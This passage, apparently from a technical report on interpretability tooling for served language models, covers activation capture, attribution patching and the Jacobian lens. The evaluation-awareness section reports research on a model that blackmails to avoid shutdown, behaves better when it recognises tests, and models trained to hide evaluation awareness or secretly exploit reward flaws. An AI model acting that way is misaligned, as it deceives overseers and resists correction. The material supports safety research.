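When the weights are frozen, the machine also doesn't have to store a weight gradient, which for 70 billion weights would take 140 GB at 16 bits. It skips roughly half of the arithmetic in the backward pass too, so the total arithmetic is about that of three forward passes, even with recomputation. A researcher who only wants gradients from layer 60 upwards can save more by recording just the last 20 layers.

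These amounts are manageable on a machine that can hold the model, at least for prompts of ordinary length. They are awkward for a working server, which is designed to leave no memory spare. When vLLM starts, it runs a forward pass on dummy inputs, measures the peak memory use, and gives the rest of its memory allowance to the key-value cache. A 91 GB record would displace the cache for 68 prompts of the same length. With recomputation, the saved layer inputs would displace the cache for four. An operator could make room by lowering the cache's share, so memory is a real constraint but rarely a decisive one, except for very long prompts such as the records of AI agents that work for hours.

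### What servers can be made to expose

Reading and changing activations avoids nearly all of these problems. The engineering goes into getting the data out without slowing the server down.

In the Kimi K2 Thinking run mentioned earlier, for example, Goodfire collected activations from one layer for 3 billion tokens to train a sparse autoencoder. This took six hours with its modified SGLang, and a simpler approach would have taken nearly a week on the same hardware. The compressed activations filled about 33 terabytes, or 11 kilobytes per token.

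Two choices kept the modification small. Goodfire read the residual stream just after the GPUs had combined their partial results, so it didn't have to assemble a vector from eight pieces. And it used only prefill, which let it do without CUDA graphs. The data then moved in three steps:

1. The server copied each block of activations to a reserved area of GPU memory, which is fast, and carried on with the next forward pass.
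2. A separate thread moved the block to the computer's main memory.
3. Another thread sorted the mixed-up tokens back into their original documents, compressed them and wrote them to disk.

The third step needs care because continuous batching puts several documents in the same batch and chunked prefill splits a document into pieces. A mistake would match activations to the wrong words without producing an error message.

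Goodfire built its steering on the same modified server but did not add a backward pass. Training the sparse autoencoder used gradients through the autoencoder, not through Kimi.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, offers similar functions in Cooney's *vLLM-lens*, a plug-in that anyone can install. It reads the residual stream and adds steering vectors. Because it looks up which tokens in a shared batch belong to each request, it can treat each request differently. For example, it can add a steering vector to one user's answer and leave another's unchanged in the same forward pass.

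The institute compared vLLM-Lens with other tools on 1,000 completions from OPT-30B, an older model with 30 billion parameters, using one GPU and saving activations from one layer. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times as fast as the Transformers library, 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens, a popular research tool, and 10.6 times as fast as the vLLM version of the research library NNsight. It was about 20% slower than vLLM running without saving activations. In a provisional test, an improved version of NNsight was as fast as vLLM-Lens on one GPU but took 1.9 times as long on four.

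In a second test, closer to audit work, the institute ran three lie-detection probes over 371 role-playing examples on machines with four H100 GPUs each. Gemma 3 27B took just under two minutes on two GPUs, and Kimi-K2.5, with a trillion parameters, took four minutes and 26 seconds on four machines. At that speed, an auditor can try a probe on one of the largest open-weight models, look at the result and try another within the hour.

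The institute acknowledges that it measured every tool on the computing cluster where it had tuned vLLM-Lens, which may favor its results, and that it left the other tools on their default settings apart from batch size. vLLM-Lens also works only with the residual stream, which matters more for planning. Anyone who wants attention patterns or the inside of a feedforward network has to edit the source code or choose a more flexible tool.

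IBM's vLLM Hook does some of this. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version released in November that captures the residual stream and attention queries and keys, and can also steer the model. It builds these functions into the server's CUDA graphs, so the server keeps the speed those graphs provide. It doesn't capture attention weights directly because fast attention kernels never store them. Instead, it saves queries and keys and computes the attention of selected heads afterwards.

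One of its uses is to detect prompt injection, where text in a document or web page is written to take over the model. The method measures how strongly selected attention heads attend to the original instructions. An example configuration file for the 8-billion-parameter Granite 3.1 model lists 41 such heads. Ko and colleagues leave the search for these heads to a separate "build" step outside vLLM. If the search requires gradients, that step computes them, and the server then needs only the list of heads.

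Researchers who only need to read a model's internal states can also use DMI. ProjectDMX's *Doing Internal-State Research on vLLM?* describes how it captures residual streams, attention projections, feedforward activations and output scores from a running vLLM model. DMI slows offline work by 0.4% to 6.8% and moderately busy online serving by an average of 6%.

Neuronpedia, a public platform for interpretability research, provides the widest access. Lin released the platform's engine as open source in August (*Introducing: interp-engine*, 2026). It runs on vLLM by default and can read or change activations at 34 standard points, which have the same names across model families. Lin reports more than 40 times the throughput of Transformers on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and about seven times the speed when running the Jacobian lens. Neuronpedia also checked the engine's outputs against other tools on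 more than 50 models and found errors in some of those tools.

| Tool | Reads | Changes activations | Backward pass through the served model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goodfire's modified SGLang | Residual stream | Yes | No |
| vLLM-Lens | Residual stream | Yes | No |
| vLLM Hook v1 | Residual stream, queries and keys | Yes | No |
| DMI | Most internal values | No | No |
| interp-engine | 34 standard points | Yes | None announced |

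The entry for interp-engine is less certain than the others. Lin lists circuit tracing among the engine's uses, and this method of mapping how features inside a model influence one another normally relies on backward passes. But the announcement describes only reading and writing. The engine also runs the Jacobian lens, but that doesn't show whether it supports gradients, because the lens needs them only for fitting. A team that wants gradients from interp-engine should test for them on a small model before planning around them. NNsight on vLLM needs the same test, because its guide documents backward passes for ordinary PyTorch models but shows only reading, changing and sampling for models on vLLM.

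A provider who agrees to supply gradients will almost certainly compute them outside the inference server. Building a backward pass into vLLM would mean writing and maintaining code for every kernel and every way of splitting a model, and the operator would still have to take GPUs away from users to run it. Loading the same weights in training software avoids that work. Researchers negotiating an agreement would therefore do better to request gradients from a copy of the model than from the production server. They would also need enough access to the server's activations and outputs to check that the copy matches.

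## Attributing an output to parts of the model

Attribution means finding the components or input tokens that produced a given answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised the sentence. Testing the right parts of the model can show which explanation is correct, and gradients help to find those parts.

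### Activation patching

Activation patching uses two prompts. The clean prompt produces the answer under study. The corrupted prompt differs in one detail that changes the right answer. For example, replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" changes it from "Austin" to "Sacramento". The researcher picks one number to measure from the output, here the score of "Austin" minus the score of "Sacramento". They then run the corrupted prompt again, replacing one component's activation with its value from the clean run and letting the later layers recompute.

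Suppose the number is −4 on the corrupted prompt and +5 on the clean one. If patching a single attention head (one of the parallel units that make up a layer's attention) raises it to −1, the patch restores a third of the difference.

Each patch takes its own forward pass. Llama 3.3 70B has 64 heads and one feedforward network in each of its 80 layers, and each of these can matter at any position. For a prompt of 100 tokens, patching them all takes

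(64 + 1) × 80 × 100 = 520,000 forward passes.

At a tenth of a second each, about 500,000 passes take 14 hours for one pair of prompts, and a study usually averages over many pairs. Testing every neuron this way is impractical. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) counted 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B in *AtP*, and testing them all at the same speed would take more than eight years.

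### Attribution patching

Attribution patching replaces all those runs with an estimate. Let M(a) be the output number as a function of one component's activation a, with everything else as in the corrupted run. Let δ be the clean activation minus the corrupted one. Patching measures M(a + δ) − M(a). A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its rates of change there, gives

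M(a + δ) − M(a) = δ · g + ½ δᵀHδ + higher-order terms

where g is the gradient of M at the corrupted activation, and H, the Hessian, is the table of rates at which g itself changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term:

estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. One forward pass on each prompt gives the activations, and one backward pass on the corrupted run gives the gradient for every component at once. Together these take about as much compute as four forward passes, whether there are 520 components or 520,000. Estimating the gradients by nudging would save no compute, since it takes more forward passes than patching does.

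The estimate is accurate only if the output changes roughly linearly with the patch. For example, the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), rises from 0 to 1 and is almost flat at both ends. Its slope at −6 is about 0.0025, so the gradient estimate of the change from −6 to 6 is about 0.03, while the true change is about 0.995.

Kramár and colleagues point out that if only one key changes, the attention weight on its token is a sigmoid of how well the key matches the query. A sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends, so its gradient there is close to zero. If a head ignores a word in the corrupted run and attends fully to it in the clean run, the word's key could get a score near zero even if that change in attention determined the answer.

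The gradient can also overestimate an effect. The sigmoid's slope at 0 is 0.25, so the gradient estimate for a move from 0 to 12 is a change of 3, when the true change is about 0.5. Overestimates do little harm because researchers can catch them with one patch. Underestimates are worse because researchers rarely patch a component that scored zero.

Cancellation also causes underestimates. A component's direct effect on the output can oppose its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, the true total is +1. An estimate that puts the indirect effect at −9.9, an error of 10%, gives a total of +0.1.

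### Repairing the estimate

Integrated gradients deals with flat regions by sampling the gradient along the whole path from the corrupted activation to the clean one:

effect = δ · (average of the gradient at a + tδ, for t from 0 to 1)

With enough samples, this is exact. For the sigmoid, six gradients at −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5 give 0.994. A single gradient at the midpoint gives 3, which is further off than the original estimate. On language models, though, the midpoint alone can work well. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that estimates from midpoint gradients came close to the true effect of patching at the point where the model reads out its answer.

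Each component needs its own path, so ten samples for each of 520,000 components would take 5.2 million backward passes. Patching the components instead would take one forward pass each and leave no error. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, put the computation at about 25 GPU-days per task for the attention heads of an 8-billion-parameter model. A faster variant moves all the components along their paths together and needs only ten backward passes in total, but each score then describes a component in a model where everything else is changing too.

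Kramár and colleagues proposed two narrower corrections in 2024:

- For queries and keys, they recompute the attention weights exactly after the patch and use the gradient only from there on. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two forward passes.
- For cancellation, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the sizes of the estimates. Blocking a layer breaks up the cancellation if one of the opposing effects runs through it. With 80 layers this takes 80 backward passes, still trivial next to 520,000 patches.

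In one test on Pythia-12B, most of the improvement came from the attention correction. Even without corrections, attribution patching found the important components with less compute than the other shortcuts tested.

### How accurate is it?

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that attribution patching was no more accurate on a version of GPT-2 Small fine-tuned to work without normalisation than on the original model. Normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each layer processes it, had seemed a likely source of the method's remaining error.

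Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to a patch. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Corrections that account only for the patched component therefore miss most of the error.

Their own remedy adds the curvature term, ½ δᵀHδ, by running a backward pass through the gradient calculation. For the sigmoid, this raises the estimate from 0.03 to 0.21, still far from 0.995, so they also offer a version that splits the patch into several steps. The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

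| Task | Attribution patching, all models tested | Llama 3.1 8B | With curvature term | With curvature term, five steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name the right one of two people | 15–22% | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Complete a year with a later one | 7–44% | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Recall a fact | 42–69% | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The fact-recall row is puzzling because integrated gradients should converge on the true effect, but with ten samples it still left an error of 41% on this task in Gemma 2 2B. Either ten samples are far too few or something other than smooth curvature causes the error.

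The remedy is also harder to recommend than it appears from the other two rows, because adding the curvature term takes two backward passes for each component, whereas patching the component takes one forward pass and gives the exact answer. Zhang and Wang's reliability score, which flags estimates that need correcting, contains the same term, so it also takes more computation than patching.

A better use of the compute is to patch some components and use the errors in their estimates to correct the estimates for the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patched 256 neurons per layer. On a single prompt, most of the errors had the same sign. They therefore spread a few dozen of these patches evenly over the neurons, ranked by estimate, and added the median error from those patches to every unmeasured estimate. They used the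 other patches on the neurons with the largest estimates.

On Qwen3-32B, correcting the estimates with the median error from an evenly spread sample of neurons cut the average error by 14% to 18% compared with spending the same time patching only the neurons with the largest estimates. Taking the median error from those neurons instead made the results worse in eight of nine settings. In the tests on Gemma 2 9B, however, patching found nearly all of the ten most important neurons with or without the correction. Researchers who only want to know the main components can skip the correction and patch the neurons with the largest estimates.

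Researchers should still test attribution patching's estimates on any new kind of model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with activation patching on two models that control robots. For one of them, π0.5, the two methods' results were not significantly correlated (r = 0.089). Attribution patching predicted that directional changes to the model's instructions would have the largest positive effect of any type of change, but the measured effect was negative. A few dozen activation patches would reveal a failure like this before anyone relied on the ranking from attribution patching.

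### Attribution graphs

A list of heads and neurons doesn't explain much, because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. Attribution graphs use more interpretable units and show how they influence one another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, introduced the method, which avoids the error of a linear approximation by holding the nonlinear parts of the computation fixed.

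1. **Build a replacement model.** Researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a large set of features that stand in for the feedforward networks. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the feedforward output of that layer and every later one. Training rewards accurate outputs with few active features. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.
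2. **Freeze it for one prompt.** The attention patterns and the divisors used in normalisation keep their values from an ordinary forward pass. An error term makes up any difference between the features' output and the original's. The frozen model then gives exactly the original output on this prompt, and the input to each feature is a plain weighted sum of what came before.
3. **Run one backward pass per target node.** The targets are the output token's score and each active feature. Each pass gives the rate w at which the target's input changes with every earlier feature. The link from a source feature to the target is the source's activation times w. Because the frozen model is linear between features, these links are exact for it.
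4. **Prune.** The software scales the links into each node, ignoring their signs, so that they add up to 1, and puts them in a matrix A. Two-step paths are then in A², three-step paths in A³, and so on. The total influence is A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix. By default, the software keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the links that account for 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one link in 500.
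5. **Label, group and test.** People name the features from texts that activate them and group similar ones. They then change a group of features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

A 20-token prompt with 235 active features per token would need about 4,700 backward passes, but these run well in batches. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* follows up to 7,500 features by default and handles 256 at a time, so it needs at most 30 batches. Reading the resulting graph takes longer, about two hours for an experienced person according to *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*.

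In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected those for saying the name of a capital. Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the Texas features with California features taken from the Oakland prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model uses the two-step path, because the intervention changed only the intermediate step and the answer changed to match.

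Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. In Ameisen and colleagues' tests on 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature, which is good enough for choosing what to test next. The replacement model is much less faithful without its error terms. The largest one built for an 18-layer research model, run without them, matched the original's next token on only half of a set of moderately difficult prompts.

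Three kinds of failure matter for alignment work:

- **Attention made the decision.** Asked to pick the year World War II ended from three options, Haiku correctly chose B. The graph traced "B" to features on the correct option but not to the reason the model attended to that option. With frozen attention, the graph can't contain that reason. Later work partly fills the gap by attributing attention scores to pairs of features, one at each position.
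- **The features don't cover the prompt.** When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term. The graph couldn't show what had set off the refusal.
- **Something stayed silent.** Haiku has features for "can't answer" that known names suppress. A false answer can result from these features being inactive, but the graph includes only active ones unless the researcher adds others by hand.

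The intervention checks are also weaker evidence for the graph than they appear. If attention is frozen during the intervention, as it was when the graph was built, the direct effect of one feature on the next is almost bound to match the graph, so the real tests are the indirect effects and the final answer. Ameisen and colleagues also tried several ranges of layers for each intervention and used the one with the largest effect, and they often had to push features well below zero to change the output.

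Gradient access is rarely the main obstacle to using this method. Training the transcoder takes much more compute than generating the graphs. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one takes 210 H100 GPU-hours for two million features on a 2-billion-parameter model, and 3,844 for five million features on a 9-billion-parameter model. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for open-weight models, and *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) reports tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters. For a much larger model, the compute to train the transcoder is the first thing to plan for.

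### Which input tokens mattered

For input tokens, a single backward pass is enough. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, start from h, the vector from which the model computes its next-token scores. Let xₜ be the embedding of token t, and Jₜ the Jacobian of h with respect to xₜ. For a chosen direction v,

influence of token t = ‖vᵀJₜ‖

where the double bars mean the length of the vector. Since vᵀJₜ is the gradient of a single number, v · h, one pass gives the influence of every token in the prompt. The choice of v determines what the scores explain.

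| Method | Direction v | What it explains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic Scope | The unembedding row for a chosen token | That token's score |
| Fisher Scope | The direction in which a small change to h most alters the output probabilities | The whole distribution |
| Temperature Scope | The direction of h itself | The length of h, which controls how confident the prediction is |

In one example, a small Llama model had to predict the politics of a person described in the prompt. Semantic Scope linked "liberal" to the word "Columbia" and "conservative" to "the South".

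Liu and colleagues tested the scores by replacing the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measuring how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. They used two datasets and six models of up to four billion parameters. For Llama 3.2 3B on passages whose last word depends on distant context, the combined score was 0.23 for random tokens, 0.67 for integrated gradients, 1.12 for the embedding multiplied by its gradient, and 1.17 for Fisher Scope.

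Fisher Scope matched or beat the best older method in all 12 comparisons, but never by more than 0.11. More usefully, it did so without using the correct token, so it suits open-ended answers where no single next word is right. However, zeroed embeddings are unlike the model's normal inputs, which may account for some of the drop.

The backward pass took 0.027 seconds in one example on a workstation GPU, less than the forward pass at 0.069 seconds, because it skipped the weight gradients. The scores are lengths, which have no sign, so a high score doesn't show whether the token pushed towards the answer or away from it. The earliest tokens can also score highly regardless of their content, because many models put unused attention on them.

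Replacing each word in turn is simple enough for a short prompt. The gradient is more useful for long records of an AI agent's work, which may have 100,000 tokens to replace.

### Screening with gradients and confirming by patching

To combine the speed of gradients with the reliability of patches, a study can screen on a copy and confirm on the deployed model.

1. **Fix the comparison.** Choose clean and corrupted prompts with the same number of tokens, so that positions line up, and one output number. Run both prompts on the server a few times without patches to see how much the number varies by itself.
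2. **Screen on the copy.** Run attribution patching over every component, with the attention correction if queries and keys are among them. Rank the components by the size of their estimates, ignoring the sign.
3. **Take a generous shortlist.** In Zhang and Wang's test on GPT-2, one attention head ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching. A shortlist of 20 would have missed it. Patching 500 candidates takes under a minute at a tenth of a second each, so there is little reason to stop at 20.
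4. **Patch each candidate on the server.** Keep those whose effect is clearly larger than the variation from step 1.
5. **Look for what the screen missed.** Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the components that did not make the shortlist. If each subset contains half of them, a missed component with a large effect will show up in about half of the runs. Patching them one at a time would almost never hit it.

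Differences between the copy and the deployed model can keep an important component off the shortlist, but they can't lead researchers to confirm a false effect, because researchers confirm every effect on the deployed model.

Step 4 needs a server that can write activations at the location being tested. vLLM-Lens is limited to the residual stream, so it can test a layer and position but not a single head. interp-engine is more promising because Lin includes attention among the points it covers, but a researcher should check that it can change one head without changing the others. The server must also not reuse stored keys and values between patched and unpatched runs. The prompts contain the same tokens, so an ordinary cache would treat them as identical and could skip the patch or carry it over into the next run.

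The last step is to patch all the confirmed components together, because effects measured one at a time may not add up. If the set removes most of the difference between the corrupted and clean runs, it accounts for most of the answer. If it removes only a third, either the shortlist was too short or some components matter only in combination, and a search that tests them one at a time will miss them.

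## Fitting a reading tool with gradients, then using it without them

Attribution requires a new backward pass for every prompt. Other methods use gradients only to build a tool, which anyone with inference-only access can then apply to any number of prompts. This suits closed models, because the developer can run the backward passes once, on a copy, and hand over the tool. The main example is the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026. It lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, now or later.

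### How the Jacobian lens works

The explainer *J-Space* (2026) gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". To continue with "eight legs", the model has to identify the animal as a spider, a word that isn't in the prompt. The Jacobian lens shows "spiders" at layer 21 of 34 and ranks it first from layers 22 to 24. The logit lens, which applies the unembedding directly to a middle layer, shows "spider" only after layer 26.

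The logit lens detects concepts late because layers don't all use the same coordinates. Suppose a residual stream had only two entries, and the unembedding mapped the first to "the" and the second to "spider". A middle layer might store the spider concept as (3, 0), which the logit lens would decode as "the". If later layers on average turn (3, 0) into (0.3, 3), applying that average change before the unembedding gives "spider".

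For a real model, the average change is a Jacobian:

J = average of (∂ final residual stream at position t′ / ∂ residual stream at position t)

The average covers many prompts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards. There is one such matrix for each layer. To read an activation h from that layer, the lens computes

word probabilities = softmax(W · norm(J h))

where W is the unembedding and norm is the model's final normalisation. Replacing J with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. The averaging matters because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes what an activation generally leads the model to say with how the model happens to use it in that sentence.

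Fitting the lens takes a simple loop:

1. Run a forward pass on a prompt of 128 tokens.
2. Pick one entry of the final residual stream, add up its values at all positions, and run a backward pass from the sum. This gives one row of the Jacobian for every layer at once.
3. Average that row over the positions in the prompt.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every entry of the residual stream.
5. Repeat the whole procedure for more prompts and average the matrices.

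Each row of W · J is a direction in the residual stream that stands for one token. Researchers can measure how strongly an activation points in that direction, or steer the model by adding or removing the direction. *JLence*, a reproduction of the method on a single Apple computer, gets a word's direction at every layer with a backward pass from that word's score. A study that needs only 30 words therefore takes 30 backward passes per prompt instead of thousands.

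The lens can only show concepts that fit in one token, so "blackmail" appears as "black" and a reader has to guess the rest. In roughly the first third of a model's layers, the words it shows are mostly noise.

### Evaluation awareness and hidden objectives

Safety tests lose much of their value if a model recognises them and behaves better as a result. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used the lens to study this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In their scenario, the model works as an email assistant and learns that an executive plans to shut it down that day and is having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "leverage", "threat" and "survival", as well as "fake" and "fictional".

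The researchers then removed the directions for 28 such tokens, including "scenario", "simulation" and "benchmark", from the model's middle layers. The share of answers in which the model called the scenario a test in its reasoning fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. In most of the other answers the model still refused on ethical grounds, so recognising the test was only part of the reason for its good behaviour. But a safety test that relied on the original result would have missed a real tendency to blackmail.

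*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review that Anthropic invited, questions this result. Removing the direction for "test" makes the model less likely to write "test", and a model that hasn't written that it is in a test may act differently for that reason alone. The original data are some evidence against this explanation. Without any removal, 29% of the answers, or about 52, didn't mention a test, and none of them contained blackmail. If not mentioning a test were enough to produce blackmail at the 7% rate seen after the removal, the chance of seeing none in 52 answers would be about 2%. Removing 28 directions across many layers may also disturb the model in other ways. Gurnee and colleagues compared the removal only with an unchanged model, so their experiment can't rule this out.

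They also used the lens to score evaluation awareness. The score is the average log-probability the lens gives to "fictional" and "simulation", minus the average for 100 unrelated words. On transcripts from audits of Claude Opus 4.6, the score separated positions that another reading tool had flagged as silently aware from the others with an AUC of 0.853, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rewriting test prompts to look more like real use lowered the score on all 11 sets of tests.

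The other tool could also be wrong, so this research needed a model whose awareness is known for each prompt. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign "§" in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from earlier activations using 22 readouts of the Jacobian lens, ten linear probes, and activation oracles, but none of these worked reliably.

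This is the most direct test so far, and it counts against using the lens to detect unspoken awareness. Two features of the experiment limit what the result shows. First, the sign mostly marks exam-style questions. In one condition it appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, but in only 5% of answers to the harmful requests in HarmBench. Recognising a quiz question may be represented differently inside a model from suspecting that a blackmail plot is staged. Second, Donnelly and colleagues fitted every tool on the original Qwen model, before the extra training, so the tools may have failed partly because the model had changed.

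The lens did better at revealing objectives that researchers had trained into a model. Gurnee and colleagues tried it on the model from Marks and colleagues' auditing game, which secretly exploits flaws in how its answers are scored. The lens's top 25 words included "reward" and "bias" at the start of the model's answers to ordinary questions, such as "What is 17 times 23?" The lens showed neither word in a version of the model without the hidden objective, and the logit lens showed neither in the model that had it. The reviewer found this impressive, but warned that training a model on a narrow subject can keep that subject constantly active in it. Objectives that arise in ordinary training may be harder to spot.

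The reviewer expects the lens to be good at suggesting explanations for odd behaviour but poor at confirming them, which seems right given the evidence. A word's appearance in the readout is a reason to run a further test, but its absence means very little.

### Does it work on other models?

The Jacobian lens did badly on GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that many interpretability studies still use. An independent replication measured how highly the Jacobian lens and the logit lens ranked the model's own next token. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. Fitting it on 150 sequences instead of 30 made no difference.

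Losing that comparison counts against the Jacobian lens less than it seems to. Gurnee and colleagues also found it the worst of three lenses at matching Sonnet 4.5's next token. They consider this expected, because the lens covers everything the model might say later. They tested instead whether a lens shows a known intermediate step, like the spider, and the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens on all six kinds of prompt. But its broad coverage doesn't explain why, in the replication, it was also worse at anticipating the five tokens after the next one, a task much closer to its purpose.

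A separate study of GPT-2 medium traced the problem to a few directions that the fitted matrix amplifies about ten times too strongly, which favours punctuation and grammatical words. The proposed fix is to add a multiple of the identity matrix:

(J + λI) h = J h + λh

With a large enough λ, the second term dominates and the readout becomes the logit lens, so the corrected lens can always match the logit lens's score. At layer 12 it did better than that, scoring 0.294 against 0.275, but this is a small lead on a small sample. The score again measures agreement with the next token, so anyone who tunes λ this way should check that the intermediate steps are still visible.

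Results on larger models are better. *JLence* covers four models from 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. When Gemma 2 9B was asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, the Jacobian lens ranked "Paris" first by layer 25, six layers before the logit lens did. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the Jacobian lens outperformed the logit lens in the middle layers even at matching the next token.

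Using the lens to change the model was less precise. Swapping the direction for France with the one for China made Gemma 2 9B name Beijing as the capital of France, as intended, but also as the capital of Germany. If directions for related concepts overlap this much in larger models too, removing "fictional" and "simulation" probably also removes some related concepts.

The reviewer and two collaborators fitted a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B and reproduced what the review calls the core claims. Their tests with foreign-language prompts and misspelled words worked, but those with poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because the model was weaker or the setup had mistakes.

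The failure on GPT-2 is therefore a reason to test the lens on each new model, but it is weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger. A bigger gap in the evidence is that most of the safety findings come from Claude models, and outsiders don't have the weights they would need to refit those lenses or repeat the blackmail experiment.

### What fitting and reading cost

Fitting the lens for GPT-2 medium took about 22 seconds per prompt on an L4, a modest data-centre GPU. A hundred prompts took 40 minutes, so the 1,000 that Anthropic used would take six to seven hours.

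Few teams need that many prompts. Gurnee and colleagues found that ten were enough to beat the other lenses on Sonnet 4.5, and that more brought only modest gains. The reviewer used 25 for the 27-billion-parameter model. For a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, fitting on four prompts took about an hour on eight H200 GPUs. Many researchers can skip the fitting because *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides lenses, each fitted on 25 prompts, for eight open-weight models of up to about 280 billion parameters.

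Using random combinations of entries also saves compute. *jspace-lenses* fitted a lens for Qwen2.5-7B, whose residual stream has 3,584 entries, with 32 backward passes per prompt. Each pass started from a random mixture of all the entries, and the noise averaged out over 1,000 prompts. That makes 32,000 passes, about as many as fitting nine prompts in full at one pass per entry. A team with limited compute could try both approaches on a small model before choosing.

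Reading is cheap if the researcher decides in advance which words to watch. Scoring the whole vocabulary at one layer of GPT-2 medium adds about 17% to the computation of a forward pass, and doing so at all 24 layers takes four times as much computation as the pass itself. Watching 1,000 chosen words in five layers adds less than 2%, because the server only has to multiply each activation by 1,000 stored directions. The share shrinks as models grow. For Llama 3.3 70B, the same watch list would take

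2 × 1,000 × 8,192 × 5 ≈ 82 million operations per token,

against about 140 billion for the forward pass, or 0.06%.

A monitor like this should use the raw scores rather than a softmax over the watch list. Softmax makes the scores add up to one, so with a list of violent words, a question about the weather would still appear to be about some kind of violence.

### Fitting on a server that allows only steering

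A researcher who can steer a model but can't run a backward pass can still build the lens. They add a small amount of one direction to the residual stream at every position of one layer and measure how the final residual stream changes. This gives one column of that layer's Jacobian. The server has to accept the steering vector and return the final residual stream, and tools such as vLLM-Lens can do both.

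The table compares the two methods for a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192. It uses a tenth of a second for each forward or backward pass, since the two take roughly the same time when the weights are frozen.

| | Backward fitting | Forward fitting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What one pass gives | One row, for every layer | One column, for one layer |
| Passes per prompt, one layer | 8,192 | 8,192 |
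| Passes per prompt, all 80 layers | 8,192 | 655,360 |
| Time for ten prompts, all 80 layers | 2.3 hours | 7.6 days |

Backward fitting is 80 times faster for the whole model. This advantage is much smaller than for a single gradient because the lens needs the full table and each nudge fills a whole column. For one layer, the advantage disappears, so a team with steering access can fit one or two middle layers in about the time backward fitting would take. One layer can be enough, since Gurnee and colleagues used only one when they gave the lens to an automated auditor.

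If the nudge is very small, rounding errors swamp its effect. On Gemma 2 9B in 32-bit precision, *JLence* reports an error of 0.5% with a nudge of 0.1, 7% with 0.01 and 33% with 0.001. Deployed models usually round to 16 bits or fewer, so they need larger nudges, which add error from curvature. The easiest way to find a size that works is to try several on a few directions.

Reading only a few activations doesn't require building the matrix. The readout needs only the product J h, which is the average effect of a nudge in the direction of h. *JLence* estimates this product with two forward passes per fitting prompt, one nudging along h and one against it. With 25 prompts, a complete readout of one activation takes 50 passes. Building the matrix for a layer becomes worthwhile only after about 4,000 activations.

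Gurnee and colleagues also describe a template lens, which uses neither gradients nor steering. They had Claude write passages that lead up to a given word, averaged the model's activations just before the word would appear, and compared this average with the averages for other words. The template lens was about as accurate as the Jacobian lens for single-token words and more accurate for longer ones, such as "photosynthesis". Each word takes a few hundred forward passes. The template lens also sometimes skips the intermediate step and shows the final answer too early.

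### Where gradients enter in other tools

Fitting a linear probe or sparse autoencoder takes gradients only through the tool, not through the language model, and some probes need no gradients. Four of the ten probes that Donnelly and colleagues tested are the difference between the average activations on two kinds of prompt. An outsider who can export activations can build either tool without the developer's help, although a sparse autoencoder needs far more activations and compute.

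Optimised steering vectors are different. Here the researcher chooses a target answer, adds a vector v to the residual stream, and repeatedly improves it:

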